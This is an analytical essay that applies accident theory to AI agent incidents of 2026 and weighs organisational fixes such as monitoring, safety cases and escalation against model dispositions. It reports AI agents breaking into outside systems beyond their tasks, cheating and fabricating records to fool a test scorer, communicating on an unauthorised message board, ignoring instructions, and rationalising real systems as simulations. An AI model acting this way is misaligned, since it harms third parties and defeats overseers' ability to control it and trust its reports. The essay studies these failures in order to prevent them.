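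Reorganising the staff is also difficult, because tight coupling and complexity require conflicting kinds of authority. A tightly coupled system needs someone who can see the whole process to give quick orders that everyone follows, but in a complex system the people closest to the equipment need freedom to act, because they are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be both centralised and decentralised. He found that the managers of risky systems usually chose too much central control.

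He therefore wanted governments to ask whether some systems should exist. If a single accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate a large area, he favoured abandoning the system, making it much smaller, or redesigning it with simpler interactions and more slack. Some of his suggestions are modest, such as not storing spent nuclear fuel on top of a power plant. Others would make systems much less efficient, and efficiency is often why engineers made them complex and tightly coupled.

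A long record without a catastrophe did not reassure him. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly if conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby had been less favourable. In Leveson's terms, the hazard had occurred 17 times without the outside conditions that turn it into a loss.

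### Organisations with very few accidents

Other researchers thought they could learn from good safety records. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. Their examples were air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on the carriers at sea.

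Carriers operated reliably even though many of the sailors were about 20 years old, half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every 40 months or so. The Navy handled this by training people constantly, so nearly everyone on board was both a teacher and a student. Newcomers questioned old habits, and long-serving petty officers defended the ones that worked. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

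Landings on aircraft carriers depended on many overlapping checks. Cables stopped each plane, and crews had to set the cables' four engines for its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship listened to the settings and spoke up if anything sounded wrong. The carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, with about a million settings, and had no recorded case of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years. Nobody recorded errors that were corrected in time, so we do not know how often only the last check caught an error.

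The carrier crews also switched between central and local authority as the situation required, which Perrow had thought might be impossible. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but flight operations ran much more informally. Junior sailors had both the power and the duty to halt them when necessary, and superiors did not punish anyone for a mistaken halt. Officers negotiated the next day's flights and asked a superior for an order only when they could not agree.

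The psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues later identified five habits of such organisations, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises:

- They study small failures and near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
- They look for several explanations of an event before they settle on one.
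- Some people always keep a close watch on current operations.
- Teams practise responding to surprises.
- Decisions go to whoever has the right expertise, and anyone can halt operations.

Air traffic control is weaker evidence against Perrow than carriers are. Rochlin and his colleagues note that controllers keep planes far apart, for example by five miles, so a mistake seldom leads directly to a collision. Perrow says that such rules loosened the system's coupling. Air traffic control's good record therefore suggests that his remedy of looser coupling works, but it is little evidence of whether good management can make a tightly coupled system safe.

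### Sagan's test, and a criticism of both sides

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so this case should have favored the high-reliability researchers. But *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) cites Sagan's work for the finding that early-warning systems, bombers on alert and command posts were so closely linked that small faults could spread and cause major false alarms.

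According to Perrow, Sagan found that training was ineffective and that units often failed to learn from accidents or sometimes learned the wrong lessons. Safety lost out to the interests of particular groups, pressure for output and "macho" values. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better. Perrow is not neutral about this conclusion, and Leveson and her colleagues point out that the near misses can support either side, because they can be read as a country's good luck or as defences that worked every time. Sagan's evidence seems most damaging to the claim that learning produced the good record, since the organisations often did not learn, but it does not show that a catastrophe was bound to happen eventually.

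Leveson and colleagues think both theories rest on vague definitions. Perrow classified whole industries, although plants in the same industry can have very different designs. He also admitted that he might have judged how complex or tightly coupled a system was partly by how many accidents it had, which would make his argument circular. They add that aviation, which he put in his most dangerous group, has few accidents, while mining, which he put in a safer one, has many.

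That last objection is less convincing, because Perrow distinguished *system accidents*, in which failures interact unexpectedly, from the much more common accidents in which one part fails and the damage follows in an obvious way. A mine can have many ordinary accidents without contradicting him. Leveson and her colleagues also cite the high accident rate of chemical plants, but Perrow had put those in the dangerous group. His theory is hard to test, though, because its supporters and critics can classify the same disaster differently afterwards. Rochlin and his colleagues listed Chernobyl and Bhopal as fitting Perrow's criteria, whereas he says that neither was a system accident, because people made large and avoidable mistakes.

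The more useful criticism is that engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. They can remove a dangerous material, separate two processes or add time between steps, all without adding another backup. Perrow agrees that redesign can help, but Leveson and her colleagues think it is possible much more often.

They are just as critical of the high-reliability research. It covered organisations chosen for their good safety records, so it cannot show that their habits caused those records. Those organisations also had unusual advantages. Their staff knew almost everything about the technology, which changed slowly, and safety seldom conflicted with their main purpose. For example, the captain of an aircraft carrier can easily cancel flights in bad weather in peacetime, but may not be able to during a war.

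Whether an operation can be stopped safely depends on what is happening around it. An aircraft carrier can usually wave off a landing safely because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots should still be able to abandon a landing, but the airport has to be designed to make this safe.

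### Large groups of AI agents

Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems could be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because their inner workings are hard to understand and they can act too fast for a person to intervene. He warned that automatic monitors and shutdown mechanisms could add failures of their own. He also expected companies to have trouble recognising near misses, because nobody may know what a near miss looks like in such a system. He made exceptions for uses in which people have time to check a decision before it takes effect, such as when a court considers an algorithm's sentencing advice.

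Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agreed that AI is complex but thought it was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected several models. They expected that to change, and it has. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes groups of agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input, so one mistake can cause a chain of errors that people struggle to detect. When the agents work at machine speed, all of these errors may occur before anyone has read the first message.

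Agents that are copies of one model can also fail together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents so close and similar that bad patterns spread quickly among them. This is closer to Perrow's point about backups with a shared weakness than to his idea of tight coupling. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, both may make the same mistake, much as one flood can disable both pumps.

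Other features of agents fit Perrow's theory badly. Operators can suspend software, whereas a reactor stays hot after shutdown. Developers can save the records of a test, restart it from the same point and change one thing at a time. Agents' behaviour varies between runs, so a single replay may not reproduce a failure. But developers can run the test hundreds of times and count the failures, which engineers could not do with the accident at Three Mile Island. Repeated tests can reveal some of the interactions that Perrow thought people would discover only through accidents.

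These advantages shrink once agents can affect the outside world. Suspending them will not reverse a payment or restore a stranger's computer, and a replay cannot recreate everything that other people were doing online at the time. Even a test may not be isolated from the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Companies can at least loosen the coupling. Bianchi and colleagues suggest asking a person to confirm an action before the system performs it, but this becomes expensive for large groups of agents. If 1,000 agents each need approval once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to check, the company needs nine people who do nothing else, and they will probably soon start approving requests without reading them. It would make more sense to require approval only for irreversible actions and put automatic delays or limits on the rest. Either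 way, the company gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive, and Maas expects competition to make companies reluctant to do so.

AI companies probably cannot match the carriers' safety record by adopting their habits. Frontier developers replace their models every few months and do not fully understand them, so they lack the stable technology and thorough knowledge that the high-reliability organisations had. Letting junior staff halt operations is still a good idea, but there is no reason to expect it to work as well as it does on a flight deck.

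Dietterich, a computer scientist, draws on both sides in proposing that AI not be used where the people around it cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police, who found 234 wanted people at 15 public events but also had 2,451 false alarms. He thinks a force could handle that many errors if officers carefully checked every match. He would not put it in the body camera of an officer facing someone believed to be armed, because that officer has no time to check.

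The rule is easier to follow than Perrow's advice to abandon a technology, which Bianchi and colleagues consider impossible for AI. A company can apply the rule to one use at a time. For example, it might let 1,000 agents look for duplicate records but not let any of them permanently erase a record.

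## The developers' case for learning through release

Frontier developers agree with Perrow that nobody can foresee every failure of a complicated technology, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that because testing can't find every danger, a company has to find the rest in use, preferably while they are small. It therefore gives a new model to a few people, watches what happens, repairs the faults and then widens access. Robinson thinks this practice, called iterative deployment, has become too dangerous for agents.

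OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the best example in favour of learning through release. OpenAI had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods and let some employees use it. They saw failures that the usual tests had missed. Once, they told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it published them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying.

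OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions through long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

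This method appeals to developers because it can reveal rare problems that a smaller test would miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 session out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, whereas 50,000 sessions of internal use have a chance of more than 99 percent. But the company should also expect about five dangerous sessions during that use. It benefits from what they reveal only if somebody notices them and the damage is small enough to repair.

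OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been monitoring the long-running model but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking a test and OpenAI did not run the same monitoring on its tests. Iterative deployment seems to have worked where OpenAI used it, but the more serious accident happened before OpenAI had deployed the model to anyone.

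### From threshold to decision

A safety framework applies a similar idea to the most severe dangers. The company names the capabilities it fears, decides in advance what level of each is dangerous, and commits to particular safeguards for models that reach it. It can then release weak models quickly, without every precaution, and add safeguards as its models improve.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because the harm they could cause would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework sets two thresholds.

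| Threshold | What the model could do | When OpenAI needs safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Make existing routes to severe harm easier | Before deployment |
| Critical | Open new routes to severe harm that have no precedent | During development as well |

When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of its safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The group makes a recommendation, and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A board committee oversees the process. Other developers divide the work differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, lists several internal councils that may approve Google DeepMind's response, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and a separate trust. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI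 Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared also set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short, though Anthropic weakened its condition in 2026.

A capability threshold changed how OpenAI worked on its Astra model before release. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for all work on Astra and monitoring whenever the model used tools. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to safer systems.

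The framework also has an exception relevant to the competition view. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not increase. A reasonable argument for this is that one company's restraint may prevent little harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But OpenAI would be judging whether the exception applies while losing customers to the rival.

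A more basic problem is that the thresholds measure a model's capabilities, while a company also needs to know how the model tends to behave. A rule that applies before deployment also has little effect on a model nobody plans to deploy, such as the research model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach beyond the framework.

By November OpenAI had a review process, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves from there to the public. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it no longer gives frontier models live internet access. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review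 these decisions, so OpenAI has not promised that the group will review them all.

### OpenAI's explanation and its repairs

OpenAI published its account of the July attack on 26 August in a technical report and a summary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to the models' behaviour, missing safeguards in internal tests, and a weak process for passing on early signs of trouble. The models cheated on tasks, persisted with tasks they could not solve, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

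Given that figure, one simple precaution is to remove impossible tasks or reward a model for stopping when it meets one. OpenAI has adopted the second. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same test. It had left these protections off to measure the models' full capabilities.

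The plan in OpenAI's technical report has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Incident response is the most relevant to organisational hazards. OpenAI promised to define which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart. The invented company lacked these rules when its engineer and safety officer each waited for the other.

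OpenAI also shortened the delay between a warning and a response. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting dangerous behaviour. If the staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In July the agents reached the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a response within about an hour would have been fast enough. That might be too slow for a faster agent, and OpenAI was still building tools to stop a test automatically if nobody responded.

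These repairs took time, computing power and staff. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It did not publish a number, but one of Reuters' sources said that a quarter of production engineers were moved. A company driven only by competition would have chosen a less demanding response, at least until it had another accident.

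In September, however, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access through a mistake in the company's settings. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with tighter controls, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly say that OpenAI caught this failure sooner and that it did less damage. But the August plan included better isolation from the internet, and OpenAI evidently resumed some training before finishing that work.

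The company later cited the disadvantage of this second pause to argue for common rules. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes the company's proposal that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any incident.

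### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more demanding change. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use them for the most capable models.

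A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. The developer might claim that a model can't reach outside systems during training. The argument could be that a network barrier blocks it and that, if the barrier fails, a monitor will stop the run. The evidence would be tests of the barrier and the monitor. A reviewer might then discover that both depend on the same server. The argument would fail even though every test result is correct, and a list of those results would not have exposed the weakness.

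Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Under OpenAI's proposal, they would have to show that continuing training is safe, so poor evidence would be a reason to wait. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and they could not.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the organisational side of OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier training. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. The performance reviews may matter most, because they would give the people with the strongest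 reason to hurry a personal reason to be careful. However, all the reviewers would still work for the company whose product a veto would delay.

Specialists in safety engineering worry that AI companies will copy the form of a safety case but lose its purpose. For a nuclear plant or an aircraft, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that safety cases for AI are mostly attempts to show, once a model is finished, that tests revealed nothing wrong with it. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during testing. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company had already decided to do.

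OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism because it applies during training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover a model's later use, inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate stages because a decision in training can create a danger that appears only in use. The reviews OpenAI announced in November improve on this by covering all the stages, but a series of reviews doesn't amount to a single argument that connects them.

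OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It is right to doubt this, because engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but no equivalent calculation predicts how a new model will behave when given an impossible task.

### What Anthropic found when it looked again

Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to two faults in the models' behaviour. The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

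It paused the partners' tests and some of its own riskier training. The tests resumed under new rules that require partners to check the isolation before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it live.

Anthropic had started some of its repairs before it knew of any incident. In April it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Critics accuse the industry of lacking this kind of foresight. But the effort overlooked tests, especially those that partners ran.

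Anthropic did not discover the incidents through monitoring. In a congressional letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then went undetected for about three months, and that the company began searching its records two days after OpenAI announced a similar failure. Anthropic later found another incident from January. Learning through release requires a company to notice its own failures, but Anthropic learned of these because a competitor had admitted to one. This supports publishing accidents, but it reflects poorly on Anthropic's monitoring at the time.

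In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its first judgement that the incidents were "closer to operational failures". It had initially accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to risk real harm to finish a task. Claude Mythos 5 worried it most. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on unless the evidence was unmistakable.

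### Is the main cause the company or the model?

These findings support an objection to organisational repair as a whole. Better procedures may stop a model from doing harm, but they don't change its harmful tendencies. In a New York Times story carried by DT Next, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project research group, attributes OpenAI's incidents both to "very bad security" and to sloppy training that gave the models such tendencies. He adds that other companies were not much better. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety but needed to improve its security faster.

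Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that OpenAI is wrong to consider its problem "mostly prosaic". This is a little unfair, since OpenAI described four kinds of misbehaviour in its models and made alignment a quarter of its plan. But there is a good argument for his view. If a model is inclined to finish its task by any means, closing the gap it used doesn't remove the inclination, and a more capable successor may find a gap the engineers missed.

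Anthropic's experiments provide the best evidence that dispositions matter. In a simulation based on its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company and the test were the same, so the difference probably lies in the models. Anthropic warns that the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated systems outside its task without being asked.

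A model's dispositions come partly from decisions the company made during training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems more than Anthropic's normal models did. Anthropic also admits that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A careless review can therefore contribute to an attack by the model months later. In Leveson's terms, approving a training task is a control action, and some of what looks like the model's fault began when a person approved a flawed task.

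Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Its checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. A company could manage its training carefully and still produce a model with bad tendencies that it neither intended nor detected.

The disagreement becomes clearer if one changes the company and the model separately.

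| | If the organisation is the main cause | If the model's dispositions are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A well-run company with the same model | The model misbehaves, but staff notice and stop it before outsiders come to harm | Serious incidents become rarer for a time, until the model or its successor finds a gap nobody foresaw |
| A badly run company with a well-behaved model | Accidents continue, because safeguards are missing and people misuse or misdirect the model | Agents cause few incidents, because they don't exploit the gaps the company leaves |

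OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That favours the organisational explanation, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so they were bound to do well on it. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for that explanation. According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the model's release after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz praised the decision and thought OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully carried it out, though perhaps still not enough.

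Bad management at Anthropic created a hazard without any model misbehaving. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. A perfectly obedient model would not have made that lapse any safer, and might have made it worse if a contractor had asked for something dangerous. By contrast, Anthropic found that models had used several faults in the isolation of its internal tests, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere. Such faults do little damage if the models that find them do nothing harmful with them.

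Both causes were necessary for the incidents of 2026. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its own incidents, and a model that stopped at the first sign of a real system would have prevented them too. If the two causes were independent, the chance of harm would be the chance that the model tries something harmful multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail, so a company could lower the risk by reducing either one. For now, organisational fixes are probably quicker. OpenAI used protections it already had to reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold, whereas Anthropic's newer models improved on Mythos 5 by less than a factor of three. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different tests.

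The two causes are connected, however. A persistent model searches for where safeguards fail, and Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. As models become more capable, companies can rely less on safeguards to make up for bad dispositions. Even a working monitor is useful only if somebody acts on its alarm. In late May, six weeks before the attack, some OpenAI staff had seen the company's agents communicating without permission.

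## Did the warnings exist, and where did they stop?

What OpenAI's staff saw in May did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July. People who hold the safety-culture view would expect that somebody with the power to act heard about the danger and explained it away, as NASA's managers did when Thiokol's engineers warned them about the cold. People who hold the systems view would expect that the warning never reached such a person, like the fact about the second O-ring that nobody entered in NASA's database. A better reporting channel would help only in the second case, and executives with better values would help only in the first.

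### From testers to decision-makers

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

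OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk to the model in what it informally calls "vibe checks", and then runs an A/B test with a small number of users. The update generally did well in the automated tests, and the users seemed to like it, but some of the experienced staff said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over their concerns, but released it because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

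The testers' unease reached the people who made the decision, but it was vague. Nobody in the hands-on testing had named sycophancy as the problem, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The decision-makers therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against the testers' unease. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position to the testers the night before Challenger's launch, when he had photographs of soot but no calculation to support his concern.

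OpenAI trusted the trial and the automated tests more than it should have. People tend to like flattery, so a trial based on users' preferences will favour a flattering model. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial measured much the same thing as the training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that the reward was a mistake. The automated tests did not depend on users' approval, but none of them measured sycophancy, which left the testers to detect it. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the trial (Willison (2025)).

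The testers also lacked authority. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. The company used its measures of deception and similar faults mostly to track progress. It has since promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a release.

The culture view fits this case fairly well, because the decision-makers heard bad news and preferred good news. But a rule change might have been enough. If OpenAI had required someone to explain the testers' unease before the release, the same people with the same attitudes would probably have found the problem, since users noticed it within days.

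### From staff to executives

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about the testing of the company's newest models. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, September 2026) that the employees worried OpenAI was not monitoring the models properly. According to DT Next, which carried the story in full, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

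The warning is well documented, because the reporters viewed messages in which the employees raised their concerns. It is less clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply or only heard about it. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. Anonymous employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

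Drew Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, replied that the company was committed to safety, took reported concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. Nothing he said contradicts the emails. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check its story against other evidence. But OpenAI's technical report on the attack supports the substance of the warning, because it confirms the gap in monitoring during tests.

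If the story is accurate, a better channel would not have helped, because the executives received the emails and answered them. They cited the release date, so the case also fits the competition view, and the two views are hard to separate here. A rival's progress can explain why the executives were in a hurry, but they still chose to answer a safety concern with a deadline.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some employees complained about security even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The story, which NDTV also carried, bases its account of warnings to executives and the board mainly on five unnamed people. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work.

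One of these warnings has a named author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was a researcher at OpenAI when he wrote it in 2023. In an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", he argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He showed the memo to some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. Reuters learned of the memo from three unnamed people.

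OpenAI disputes how serious these weaknesses were. It says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain the numerical values that determine how a model behaves.

Most of these warnings were about spies and thieves, so they hardly predicted what OpenAI's agents did in July. But three people made a complaint to Reuters that does fit. They said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models, and that employees often modified the tools and did not always check whether the changes had created weaknesses. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly. The company had apparently received a relevant warning in a long list of other complaints, which helps explain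 why it didn't act on the warning but does little to excuse it.

People outside OpenAI also had trouble raising warnings. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. According to messages seen by the New York Times, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the weaknesses. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

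In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire private chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. They all responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

The two cases point to different faults. In Ron Westrum's terms, the response to Hacktron's researchers showed irritation with the messenger, and the apology only partly repaired this. Wardle's contacts were willing to help as soon as they heard about the flaw, so the obstacle was the official channel, and a researcher without friends at OpenAI might have given up.

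### From agents to their overseers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could themselves have given the first warning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked for signs that any agent had tried to warn anyone. The three investigators, from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

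Agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. But the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent actually alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some agents raised their concerns on the unauthorised message board the agents had created, where most of the other users were taking part in the attack.

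About 700 agents joined the attack. If each had a 1 percent chance of alerting a person and they decided independently, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 99.9 percent. But roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of one research model, so they were likely to make the same choice, which would make the chance of an alert much lower. Training could make agents more willing to report a danger, but the company would also have to give them somewhere to report it.

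The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out deception. At least 7 percent of the transcripts also contained false records, which agents had created while trying out ways to fool the test's automated scorer. The investigators noticed only small and obvious examples, and found little sign that the records were meant to deceive people. Still, an overseer who reads such a transcript cannot assume it is a complete record of what the agent did.

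Several people at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem before the attack. The dates and events below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents continued to communicate in June |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Suspicious activity linked to a cybersecurity test and a message board | The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
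| 5 July | Incident responders, after another alert | Signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal system | They took the system offline, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion, which it announced publicly | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff, after an alert | Unusual activity linked to the same kind of test | They investigated and stopped the active tests |
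| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both were dealing with the same stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. They had a false model of the system when testing resumed, even though other employees had the information to correct it. This is strong evidence for the systems view. On the delay condition, detection happened in May, but escalation was unfinished when the harm occurred.

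Within about a day of the July alert, OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found. It also reported the flaw to the software's developer and switched to a clean copy of the system, which erased the messages. But it dealt with the damage without changing the agents' behaviour, much as the Coal Board at Aberfan dealt only with the most visible problem. On 8 July agents began to communicate again by other means, and more than 50 joined a new message board within a few hours.

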